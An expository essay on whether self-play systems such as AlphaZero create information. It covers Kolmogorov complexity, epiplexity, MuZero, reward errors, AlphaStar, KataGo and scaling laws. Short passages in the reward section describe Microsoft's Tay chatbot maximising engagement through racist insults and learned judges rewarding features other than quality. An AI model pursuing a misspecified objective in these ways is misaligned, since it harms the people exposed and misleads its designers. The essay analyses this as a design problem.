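The Kolmogorov complexity of an object *x*, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. For the results of a million coin flips, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself. Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

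If a program *f* turns *x* into f(x), then a description of *x* and a description of *f* are together enough to produce the result:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where *c* is a small constant. AlphaZero's weights are a result of this kind. A computer derives its "random" choices from a starting number, the seed, so anyone who has the rules, the training program and the seed can repeat the training and get the same weights. Their Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about the combined length of those three inputs. (DeepMind's actual runs used thousands of chips whose timing could vary, but a program could do the same work in a fixed order.)

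Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is also short, while AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of weights. At four bytes each, ten million weights occupy 40 megabytes. By Kolmogorov's measure, nearly all of that is redundant, because the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce the weights. Perfect play would have an even shorter description, because backward induction is a short program that needs no seed. The complete table for Go, which has more than 10¹⁷⁰ entries, has a Kolmogorov complexity no greater than the combined length of that program and the rules.

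Claude Shannon's measure of information leads to a similar result. It applies to uncertain outcomes: one with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits, so a fair coin flip carries one bit. The average over all outcomes is the entropy. The mutual information I(W; X) is the number of bits by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about W. By the data processing inequality, if someone computes Y from X without consulting W again, then

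I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X).

Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a license plate and make it easier to read, but the new image can't contain more information about the plate than the photograph did. Once the rules of the game and AlphaZero's training program are given, the random seed is the only uncertain input. If the seed is 64 bits long, the entropy of the trained weights is at most 64 bits.

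Finzi and colleagues consider it plainly wrong to conclude that AlphaZero learned next to nothing. The inequalities are correct, but neither measure accounts for how much computation is needed. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length, so a program that runs for a century counts the same as one of equal length that finishes in a second. Shannon's theory treats whatever follows from known facts as already known.

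*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) proves that two strings can contain the same information even though a question that is easy to answer from one is infeasible to answer from the other. The proof uses a one-way permutation, a reversible function that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. Scrambling a random string of *n* bits with this function preserves all *n* bits of information. The question is whether the number of ones at some randomly chosen places in the original string is odd or even. Anyone with the original can count them, but no efficient method does noticeably better than guessing from the scrambled string. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, as cryptographers generally do.

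### Logical depth

In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure that takes computing time into account. An object's logical depth is the running time of the fastest program that produces it, counting only programs at most *s* bits longer than the shortest one. The allowance *s* keeps small peculiarities of the shortest program from determining the result.

A deep object has a short description that takes a long time to unfold. A string of alternating digits is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin flips is also shallow, because its shortest program is little more than a copy of the string, and copying is fast. Doty and Moser proved that both kinds of string are also shallow under two versions of depth based on limited computing.

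According to the slow growth law described in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. Bennett illustrates the law with a bottle of sterile nutrient, which will not turn into bacteria, although complexity can build up over geological time.

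This fits AlphaZero well. The rules of chess are shallow, and the only known short program that produces the trained weights took 45,000 chip-hours of self-play to run. That running time doesn't prove that the weights are deep, since a much faster program of about the same length might exist. Nobody can settle the question by calculation, because no general method exists for computing Kolmogorov complexity.

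Depth also doesn't distinguish knowledge from noise. If a short scrambling program takes a year to run and has no shortcut, its output is deep, but a learner who examines it will find no pattern.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues make the observer's computing budget part of the definition of information. Their measure, epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing can learn from data. To define it, they consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and runs within a time limit T. The best of these programs, P*, has the smallest value of

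|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to record the data X using the program's predictions. Better predictions reduce the second term but usually require a longer program. For P*, the program that minimizes the sum of the two terms, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to this observer.

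Suppose a dataset is a million bits long. If the bits are coin flips, the best program is one line that assigns equal probability to 0 and 1, and a million bits of randomness remain. If the bits alternate, one line predicts nearly everything. The epiplexity is tiny in both cases because the best program is so short. Now suppose a 20,000-bit program predicts the data well enough to leave only 600,000 bits of randomness, and no other program gives a total below 620,000 bits. The epiplexity is then 20,000 bits, the length of the program. With only 10,000 bits of the same kind of data, that program would save 4,000 bits but add 20,000 bits of its own, so using it would increase the total. More data therefore usually means more epiplexity.

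Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks on the data and estimate how much information the weights have absorbed. The simplest estimate uses the loss curve, which shows how many bits the network needs to encode each new piece of data as training goes on. The area between this curve and its final level is the estimated epiplexity. The area is large when the loss declines steadily over a long period, and small when the loss never falls, as with random data, or falls almost at once, as with very simple data.

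The loss-curve estimate rests on a heuristic argument. A more rigorous method trains a second network on samples from the first and adds up the differences between their predictions. The loss-curve estimates are typically several times larger, but the two sets of results correlate well across the datasets tested. Both depend on the type of network and how well the researchers tune it, so comparisons between datasets are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

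### Three short rules

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, which all update at the same time. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict from a starting row of 64 cells the row 48 steps later. They estimated the information in 100 million tokens of these later rows, given the starting rows.

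| Rule | How a cell updates | Randomness left | Structure learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value | low | low |
| 30 | takes its left neighbor's value, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbor is 1 | very high | almost none |
| 54 | keeps its own value, reversed if either neighbor is 1 | medium | high |

Under rule 15, the starting row reappears after 48 steps, shifted 48 places to the right, and the networks soon learned to predict this. Under rule 30, the networks made no progress, although a program of a few lines can calculate the answer exactly. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks trained. This rule produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, so there is a lot to learn that is neither trivial nor unpredictable.

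Rules 30 and 54 are nearly the same instruction with the roles of two cells exchanged, and they take the same amount of computation. So a short set of rules and a lot of computation don't guarantee anything to learn. Go might have been like rule 30, with values so irregular that no network of a practical size could estimate them. We know otherwise mainly because programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned to play it well.

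Another experiment with rule 54, over 64 steps, suggests why a learner may need a long program to predict the results of a short one. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others wrote out every fourth row first. At low computing budgets, direct prediction worked better, and the estimated epiplexity rose with the budget. Beyond a certain budget, writing out intermediate rows suddenly worked better, and the estimate fell sharply.

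Finzi and colleagues infer from the results that the direct networks had been learning more and more patterns and collisions, while the others eventually learned the rule itself and applied it. They didn't examine the networks to check this. They draw the same comparison for chess. With unlimited computing, the best player is a short program that carries out backward induction, while a player with a realistic amount of computing needs AlphaZero's millions of weights. If they are right, AlphaZero's knowledge of chess replaces calculations that are too large for anyone to run.

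### How well the account fits AlphaZero

Finzi and colleagues use AlphaZero as a motivating example but do not measure the epiplexity of its games. Their chess data come from human games on Lichess. They wrote each game in two orders, with the moves before the final board or after it. Working out the moves from the final board is harder than the reverse, and the board-first version had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from this version solved chess puzzles about as well as the other models and were better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that epiplexity is related to useful knowledge, although the researchers caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

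AlphaZero would also be harder to measure than a collection of games, because its data change as it learns. Researchers have begun to use epiplexity in such settings. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) uses it to check that a self-play system's output is improving, and *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to self-play between language models.

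The mathematical results are much weaker than would be needed to explain AlphaZero. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. At that rate, doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. They think it likely that the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's own length by any amount, as AlphaZero seems to show, but they don't prove it.

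*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, raises a further difficulty. If a learner receives the code of the simulator that produced its data, the epiplexity of the data given that code can collapse, because no hidden mechanism is left to discover. This could apply to AlphaZero, which has the rules of its games from the start. But code helps in this way only if the learner has enough compute to run it. Anyone with the code for rule 54 can run it for 48 steps and get the exact answer, but nobody has enough compute to run backward induction on Go. The correct values of Go positions could therefore have high epiplexity even for a learner that knows the rules. This argument is plausible, but nobody can test it directly without knowing those values.

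### What the random seed adds

The seed is the only input that differs between two otherwise identical training runs, but at 64 bits it is far too short to contain much knowledge. A pseudorandom generator can stretch it into billions of random-looking digits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure generator has almost no epiplexity, so nearly all of it is noise to an observer with a realistic time limit.

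Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, reach a similar conclusion using Shannon's measure. Randomness inside a training program adds no information about the task unless it is connected to the task. It provides varied attempts, and the program needs a separate signal to tell the good ones from the bad. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the related point that a noisy process can create information, but none of it is about anything that came earlier.

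AlphaZero fits this description, since its independent training runs ended at similar strength. The random seed may still have influenced which of several similarly good moves a run preferred, such as whether it came to favor the Berlin defense.

### Discovery or definition

Epiplexity measures something different, so it doesn't contradict the older inequalities. Whether AlphaZero created "new information" therefore depends partly on how information is defined. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes an earlier alternative, V-information, which also accounts for the observer's limits and allows computing to create information. The paper also gives a more modest description, in which computing adds no information in an absolute sense but can make structure accessible to an observer who couldn't reach it before.

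Li and colleagues keep Shannon's measure and explain the gain by an outside signal. Let X be the correct behavior, D the training data and Z the trained model. If the model learns only from the data, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D). If training also uses a signal S, such as the verdicts of a program that checks answers, the limit rises to

I(X; D) + I(X; S | D),

where the added term is what the signal reveals about X beyond the data. In AlphaZero's case, the results of finished games could serve as S. But the rules already determine X, so an observer who knew them and had unlimited computing would have no uncertainty for the results to remove. The results are informative only to a learner that hasn't worked out all the consequences of the rules. Limited computing is therefore essential to this explanation too, even though it doesn't appear in the formula.

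Mathematics presents the same puzzle. The blog post *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* points out that a short program could list every theorem the proof checker Lean accepts by trying all possible strings. The set of these theorems therefore has low Kolmogorov complexity, yet mathematicians who know the axioms still have discoveries to make. AlphaZero also made discoveries in the ordinary sense, because it found strong moves that followed from the rules but that nobody had known. Unlike a theorem in Lean, however, its evaluation of a position comes without a proof and can be wrong.

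## What do the rules and the win signal each contribute?

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go they built into the program, all of which someone would have to replace for it to learn a different game. The most important item is the exact rules, which the search uses to look ahead.

The list also includes a scoring method. People usually stop playing before they have closed every border, because both players can see who will own what. They agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. Two programs that play random moves can't reach such an agreement, and their games may end in positions that the usual scoring rules don't cover. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which treats every stone on the board as alive. Players get one point for each of their stones and one for each empty intersection in areas that touch only their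 stones. This gives a definite result in any position. For tournament games, Silver and colleagues used Chinese rules.

The other items concern the game's structure. The network receives the position as a 19-by-19 image, and its convolutional layers detect the same small patterns everywhere on the board. The program also uses the board's rotations and reflections, and always presents the board from the viewpoint of the player to move.

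Silver and colleagues dropped the rotations and reflections in AlphaZero and stopped tuning the search settings for each game. But they also had to add some knowledge, because chess and shogi have more complicated rules than Go.

| Built-in knowledge | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for looking ahead | yes | yes |
| Tromp–Taylor scoring in Go | yes | yes |
| Input shaped like the board | yes | yes |
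| Rotations and reflections | yes | no |
| Search settings tuned for the game | yes | only the exploration noise |
| Special rules in the input, such as castling and repetition | none | yes, in chess and shogi |
| Games that run too long | scored as they stand | drawn in chess and shogi, scored in Go |

The network's input for chess is a stack of 119 grids, compared with 17 for Go. Its policy covers 4,672 possible moves, arranged by starting square, direction and distance. Replacing this arrangement with a plain list of moves slowed training slightly but barely changed the final result, so AlphaZero's strength did not depend on how the moves were arranged.

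### Was the search built-in knowledge too?

The list leaves out the search method and most of the network's design. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objects in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that programmers built these in as well. He describes a mind or a program as the product of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero did not learn tree search from its games, nor did it learn from them to look for the same pattern all over the board.

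Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program for Atari video games. That program received only the pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it had no tree search. Marcus assumes that it could not have reached the same strength at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its success to its additional structure. This is plausible, but he cites no experiment. He also suspects, without evidence, that DeepMind tried the Atari program on Go and did not report the failure.

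The AlphaGo Zero paper itself supports Marcus on network design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same collection of self-play games and combined each with the same search. Replacing the older type of convolutional network with a residual one added over 600 Elo points. Using one network for both policy and value, instead of two, added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points higher should score about 97%. Because the data were identical, these gains came from people's design decisions.

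The best reply is that none of this is knowledge about how to play well. With random weights, the same network and search contain no information about which corner sequences are good. The residual design came from image recognition, and it also worked in chess and shogi, which suit it less than Go does. In chess, for example, a pawn's options depend on its row, and a queen can cross the board in one move. In Marcus's terms, DeepMind removed the knowledge of good play but kept the algorithms and representations. Silver and colleagues call their starting point "tabula rasa", which is therefore too strong. Their central claim, that the program needed no human games or advice, holds despite the objection.

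Marcus also pointed out that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game. He expected that a program for both board games and Atari games would need more built-in machinery than either existing system. DeepMind built a program that played both within two years.

### Taking the rules out of the search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, which searches without an exact copy of the game. It has three parts:

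- *h* turns the recent positions into a hidden state, a collection of numbers with no fixed meaning.
- *g* takes a hidden state and a move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
- *f* takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

To judge the position after three moves a₁, a₂ and a₃, MuZero applies *h* once, *g* three times and *f* once. Leaving out the predicted rewards, this is

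(p, v) = f(g(g(g(h(position), a₁), a₂), a₃)).

AlphaZero would have played the three moves on an exact internal board and shown the resulting position to its network.

MuZero learns all three parts together from its own recorded games. Training takes a position from a game, computes its hidden state, and gives *g* the five moves actually played next. After each move, it compares the predicted policy with the search probabilities recorded at that point in the game, and the predicted value with the final result. Nothing requires the hidden state to resemble a board. But if one of the five moves captures a large group of stones, the later search probabilities and the result will reflect the capture, so the network can predict them well only if its hidden state changes accordingly. The network thus learns the consequences of the rules that matter for choosing moves.

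AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places, and MuZero has a learned substitute for each. Outside the search, the real rules stayed.

| Use of the rules | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position after a move, in the search | exact | learned hidden state |
| Legal moves, deeper in the search | exact | no restriction |
| End of the game, in the search | exact result | the network's value |
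| Legal moves in the current position | exact | exact |
| Playing out the real game | exact | exact |
| Result of the real game | exact | exact |

MuZero's search may therefore consider illegal moves. It seldom does, because the network soon gives very low probabilities to moves that never occur in the recorded games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, so MuZero is trained to treat a finished game as one that goes on forever with the same result.

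MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it became slightly stronger despite having a smaller network (16 residual blocks instead of 20), and it still matched AlphaZero in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in its training. The same algorithm also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. MuZero therefore learned a usable substitute for the rules of very different games, which answers one of Marcus's points. But it needed an additional component to do so and still had tree search and convolution built in, which supports another of his points.

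In early 2018, before MuZero, the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio warned of a "huge difference" between a perfect model of an environment and a learned one, especially when the reality is complex (Quanta Magazine, *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World*, 2018). For board games, the difference turned out to matter little. Guei, Ju and colleagues investigated why in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024). They trained small versions of MuZero on 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (where players try to line up five stones) and three Atari games. They also trained a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game.

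The pictures of the board games were accurate a few moves ahead but blurry after 20. The search trees contained stones on occupied points and moves made after the game was over. In one Gomoku search, White completed a line of five after Black had already won, but the network still valued the position as a win for Black. In Go, single values became less accurate with depth, while averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors, probably because the network overestimated some positions and underestimated others. Silver and colleagues had explained AlphaZero's tolerance of its network's mistakes in a similar way. MCTS averages over many evaluations, whereas the search in traditional chess programs can pass a single large error up to the current position.

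The Atari games support Bengio's point about complexity better. The learned models were less accurate there, and performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell when Guei and colleagues ran searches of several thousand simulations. In Pong, averaging did not reduce the errors because they were all in the same direction, but they remained too small to affect play.

MuZero shows that a program can look ahead without exact rules, but not that it can learn a game without any source of them. Every recorded game came from an environment that enforced the rules, so MuZero learned about them from experience instead of from a simulator in the search. The designers also supplied some information about the rules. For chess, they extended the input from the last eight positions to the last 100 so that the network could predict draws. A chess game is drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or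 pawn move, and eight positions are too few to predict that.

### Why some games have to end with a result

MuZero also kept the exact result of every game. Without results, no amount of information about the moves could determine who is ahead. Backward induction derives the value of an unfinished position from the positions that can follow it, and without the results of finished games, its equation has more than one solution. It would hold if every position had a value of 0, or if White won from every position, with a value of +1 whenever White is to move and −1 whenever Black is. The equation only requires the values of neighboring positions to be consistent, so the results of finished games are needed to exclude the wrong solutions.

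The win signal can also change while the moves stay the same. In the stone game, the first player wins from seven stones by taking one. If whoever takes the last stone loses instead, the player to move loses with one, four or seven stones left, so the first player has no winning move. Marcus makes the related point that AlphaZero might have to train from scratch if the aim were to lose.

During training, game results correct the network through the squared error (z − v)², where *z* is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the value the network predicted. Suppose the network gives a certain kind of position a value of 0.6, but the player to move wins only 40 of 100 such games and loses the rest. The average squared error is then 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 1.6² = 1.6. The lowest possible error is 0.96, reached when *v* equals the average result, (40 − 60)/100 = −0.2. Training therefore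 pulls the value down toward −0.2, and the next searches stop steering toward these positions.

The result is exact for the finished game but only a rough guide to the positions before it. A player may reach a winning position and then lose, so the program stores −1 for a position that should have been scored +1. Results are more reliable for positions near the end of a game, where few moves remain in which to make a mistake. Because the final score is exact, the program can learn to play endings well, and the results then become more informative about the middle of the game too.

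### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose that the scoring program itself makes mistakes. It records the opposite result in a random share ε of all games, whatever happened in them. If the true result is *z*, the expected recorded result is

(1 − ε) · z + ε · (−z) = (1 − 2ε) · z.

A draw stays a draw because its *z* is 0. Over many games, a move with a true expected result of *q* gets a recorded average of (1 − 2ε) · q. If one move is better than another, with q₁ > q₂, their recorded averages differ by (1 − 2ε)(q₁ − q₂). This difference is positive when ε is below one half, so the better move still has the higher recorded average.

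However, the number of games needed to detect the difference grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The table compares a move that wins 70% of games (q = 0.4) with one that wins 60% (q = 0.2).

| Share of results flipped | Recorded average, better move | Recorded average, worse move | Games needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.16 | about 1.6 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.10 | about 4 |
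| 40% | 0.08 | 0.04 | about 25 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

At error rates above 50%, the order reverses and the program learns to lose. At smaller error rates, if all the values shrink toward zero, the exploration bonus in AlphaZero's search counts for more, and the designers might have to reduce it.

The errors don't need to be equally common for wins and losses. If the scoring program flips a share α of wins and a share β of losses, the expected recorded result is (1 − α − β) · z + (β − α). The second term is the same for every move, so the moves keep their order if α + β is below 1. The order can change when the error rate depends on how a player plays.

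Suppose the two moves still win 70% and 60% of games, but a fault in the scoring program counts half the losses after the second move as wins. The second move now seems to win 80% of its games, which gives it a recorded average of 0.6, against 0.4 for the better move. More games would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong move. In general, if *b* is the average scoring error for a move, the playing program compares q₁ + b₁ with q₂ + b₂, and it picks the worse move whenever b₂ − b₁ is larger than q₁ − q₂. Training then produces more of the positions that are scored wrongly, because reaching them raises the recorded average.

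One possible source of such an error in AlphaZero was the limit on game length. Chess and shogi games that ran too long counted as draws, so a player in a lost position could gain by stalling until the limit. AlphaZero's results against Stockfish suggest that this did little harm.

AlphaGo Zero also recorded the wrong winner when it resigned a game that it could have won. These errors were not random, because they occurred in positions that the network undervalued. Without a check, training on the recorded losses could have reinforced the network's low estimates of those positions. To guard against this, AlphaGo Zero played some games to the end even when it would otherwise have resigned.

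Outside games, people usually have to write the goal themselves. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave Quanta Magazine the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 with the goal of engaging people. In his account, racist insults turned out to be the best way to do that, and Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. The score may have measured engagement accurately, but engagement was the wrong thing to measure. Learned judges can have the same problem if they consistently give higher scores for some feature of an answer other than its quality.

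### When winning teaches too little

An exact result can still be of little use if it comes after thousands of decisions. In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. A game takes about ten minutes and thousands of actions, and at each step a player has around 10²⁶ options. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, explain why trial and error works poorly here. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often. It would have to carry out a long and precise series of actions by chance to discover that aircraft can be worthwhile.

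Their program, AlphaStar, reached a level above 99.8% of ranked human players, but it relied on human games in several ways. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, it was penalized for moving away from the imitating policy. It also received extra rewards for following strategies sampled from human games, such as the order of a player's first 20 buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues added these uses of human games one at a time in a smaller experiment.

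| Version of AlphaStar, or comparison program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Program that never acts | 0 |
| AlphaStar without human data | 149 |
| Built-in "very easy" opponent | 418 |
| Built-in "elite" opponent | 603 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| With human strategies as well | 1,540 |

The version that learned from scratch was far weaker than the easiest opponent supplied with the game. Starting from human play and then training on results scored only 84 points higher than imitation alone. Requiring the program to also stay close to human play throughout added another 380 points, the largest gain from reinforcement learning. Human games thus served mainly to keep the program trying sensible strategies, so that it could learn something useful from its wins and losses.

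This contrasts clearly with AlphaGo Zero, but game length is not the only difference. AlphaStar had no tree search and could not see the whole map. The experiment also covered only one map, one pairing of armies and 10 billion steps. More training might have improved the version without human data, so the result doesn't show that learning from scratch was impossible, only that it was very inefficient.

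Designers can also use shaped rewards, which give a player points during the game for things that usually help it win, such as collecting resources. OpenAI used them to train OpenAI Five, a program that plays the team video game Dota 2, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists their weights in an appendix. According to Vinyals and colleagues, OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of its online opponents, though in a version of the game with some simplified rules and fewer characters to choose from.

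Shaped rewards include human judgments about good play, and a wrong judgment causes systematic errors. For example, a Go program might receive its winning margin as a reward. Suppose one move leads to a win by two points in 90% of games and a loss by two points in the rest, for an average margin of 1.6. Another leads to a win by 30 points in 60% of games and a loss by 10 in the rest, for an average of 14. The program would choose the second move, even though it loses four times as often.

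KataGo, the open-source Go program, uses the margin more safely. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) observes that the result of a game is noisy and has only two values, but follows directly from who owns each point of the board at the end and how far ahead the winner is. KataGo's network learns to predict ownership and score in addition to the winner, so each finished game supplies 361 ownership labels and a score along with the win or loss. If a player wins the game but loses a group in one corner, the result alone gives every earlier position the same favorable label, while the ownership labels also record the loss in the corner.

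Two further terms in the loss deal with the score. One rewards the network for predicting the exact margin, and the other for placing most of its probability near the right one, so that a guess that is off by one point is penalized less than a guess that is off by 50. In the paper's tests, removing the ownership and score targets made learning noticeably less efficient.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo beat two earlier open-source programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after only the equivalent of 513 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. That figure reflects all of KataGo's improvements combined, including some handcrafted input features. The paper also notes that KataGo doesn't use these additional predictions to choose its moves. They help the network interpret the board, while the program still plays to win.

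The ownership labels are as exact as the win signal, because the same scoring rules produce both. A chess result can't be broken down this way, because a checkmate counts the same however many pieces are left, and the winner may have sacrificed a queen to get there.

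## What does search contribute, and how much computing does it take?

Even KataGo's ownership labels describe only the final board, not the move a player should have chosen. AlphaZero gets its guidance on individual moves from search, which produces better move probabilities than the network does alone. The network is then trained to match those probabilities.

Silver and colleagues therefore call the search a policy improvement operator. They describe the whole loop as a form of policy iteration, a method from 1960 that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position. Policy improvement then changes the policy to favor moves that lead to better positions.

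### Storing one move of lookahead at a time

Suppose a program learning the stone game, in which taking the last stone wins, starts by always taking one stone. It works out who would win from each pile if both players did this. Then, for each pile, it looks one move ahead and chooses a move that leaves the opponent in a losing position. If both moves are equally good, it keeps the old one. These moves become the policy for the next round.

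| Stones left | Starting policy | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Winning move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 |
| 2 | take 1 | take 2 | take 2 | take 2 | take 2 |
| 3 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | none |
| 4 | take 1 | take 2 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 |
| 5 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 2 | take 2 |
| 6 | take 1 | take 2 | take 2 | take 1 | none |
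| 7 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 |

After three rounds, the program plays correctly from every pile it can win, although it never looked more than one move ahead. With five stones, it must take two and leave three to win. It finds this move only in the third round, once it has rated three stones as a loss and four as a win for the player to move.

A round of improvement can make some moves worse. With four stones, the starting policy happened to choose the right move, but the first round replaced it with the mistake of taking two. Taking two beats an opponent who always takes one, but loses to the improved opponent of the next round.

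AlphaZero looks many moves ahead to compensate for errors in its network's value estimates. The network also stores each improvement only approximately, because changing its weights for one position changes its output for others.

### The network with and without search

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in their tournament twice after its 40 days of training. With search it was rated 5,185. The network alone, which simply played its most probable move, was rated 3,055. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score is

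E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a gap of 2,130 points, the network alone should win about one game in 211,000. Nobody has played such a match, and the formula is unlikely to be accurate at such extremes, but the difference is clearly enormous. (The paper prints the formula with *e* in place of 10, which would give one game in 206. That version contradicts the paper's own statement that 200 points correspond to a 75% chance of winning.)

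The gap between the program with search and the network alone is larger than the improvement that one round of training is meant to store, because the tournament program searched more than the program did in training. It had five seconds per move, enough for about 20,000 simulations at the speed of the training games, which used 1,600 per move. Training still stored considerable strength in the network. By the formula, the network alone, evaluating only one position per move, should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan using its full search.

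### How strength grows with computing

Most of the computing in this kind of training goes into search. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used roughly 800 simulations for every position the network trained on.

Few researchers can afford to repeat such a run at many budgets, but smaller games make this possible. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the networks and the length of training. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and compared them in about 700 million games. To measure their strength against a known standard, Jones also matched the best snapshots against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of these sizes.

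On every board, very small amounts of training computation produced no improvement over random play. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in computation raised the best achievable strength by about 500 Elo points, until the models reached perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

On the 9×9 board, reaching near-perfect play took a little under three hours on one graphics card. If the sevenfold growth continued up to 19×19, the size of a Go board, the same card would need almost 100,000 years. Jones didn't test boards that large, though results on small boards did predict results on larger ones up to 9×9. AlphaGo Zero could become superhuman with a feasible amount of computing because beating people at Go doesn't require perfect play.

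Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found equally regular growth in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They give each player a strength γ, such that player 1 has an expected score of γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂) against player 2. The Elo rating is then 400 · log₁₀ γ. In both games, strength grew with the training compute *C* as

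γ ∝ C^0.55.

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies a player's strength by about 3.5, which adds 220 Elo points.

| | Hex | Connect Four and Pentago |
|---|---|---|
| Elo gained from ten times the computing | about 500 | about 220 |
| Expected score with twice the opponent's computing | about 70% | about 59% |
| Expected score with ten times the opponent's computing | about 95% | about 78% |

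Neumann and Gros don't know why the growth is slower than in Hex. They suggest the cause could be the type of game or the design of the networks, since Jones increased both width and depth while they changed only the width. Either way, a rate measured in one game may not hold in another.

They also found that the best network size grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in computing. If that trend held at the amount of computing DeepMind used, the best networks would be much larger than those of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. But this is a long extrapolation from small games and a simpler type of network, so it isn't strong evidence that DeepMind's networks were too small.

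Larger networks don't always play better. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, AlphaZero models improved with size up to a point and then became worse. Perfect play doesn't explain the decline, since Oware models trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the decline to how often each position appears in training. In Connect Four and Pentago, a few positions, mostly openings, are very common, and most others are rare. The networks evaluate the common positions best, even though openings are the hardest to calculate. Games of Oware and checkers often converge on the same endings, so some late positions are also very common. The larger networks evaluated these endings better but became worse at the early positions, which matter more. The evidence for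 this explanation is a correlation across four games. If the explanation is right, the benefit of more computing depends on which positions self-play produces.

### Exchanging search for training

Developers can use computing power for training or for search during play. Jones measured the trade-off between them on the 9×9 Hex board. For every tenfold increase in training, a model could reach the same strength with about one fifteenth of the search. For example, if a model needs 300 simulations per move, ten times as much training would let it play equally well with about 20.

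Jones had expected search during play to take much less computing than training. Jones's proposed explanation is that search has to find a good move only for the current position, whereas training has to improve the network for every position it might meet. However, developers train the network once but run search at every move, so additional training is more worthwhile for a program that will play many games.

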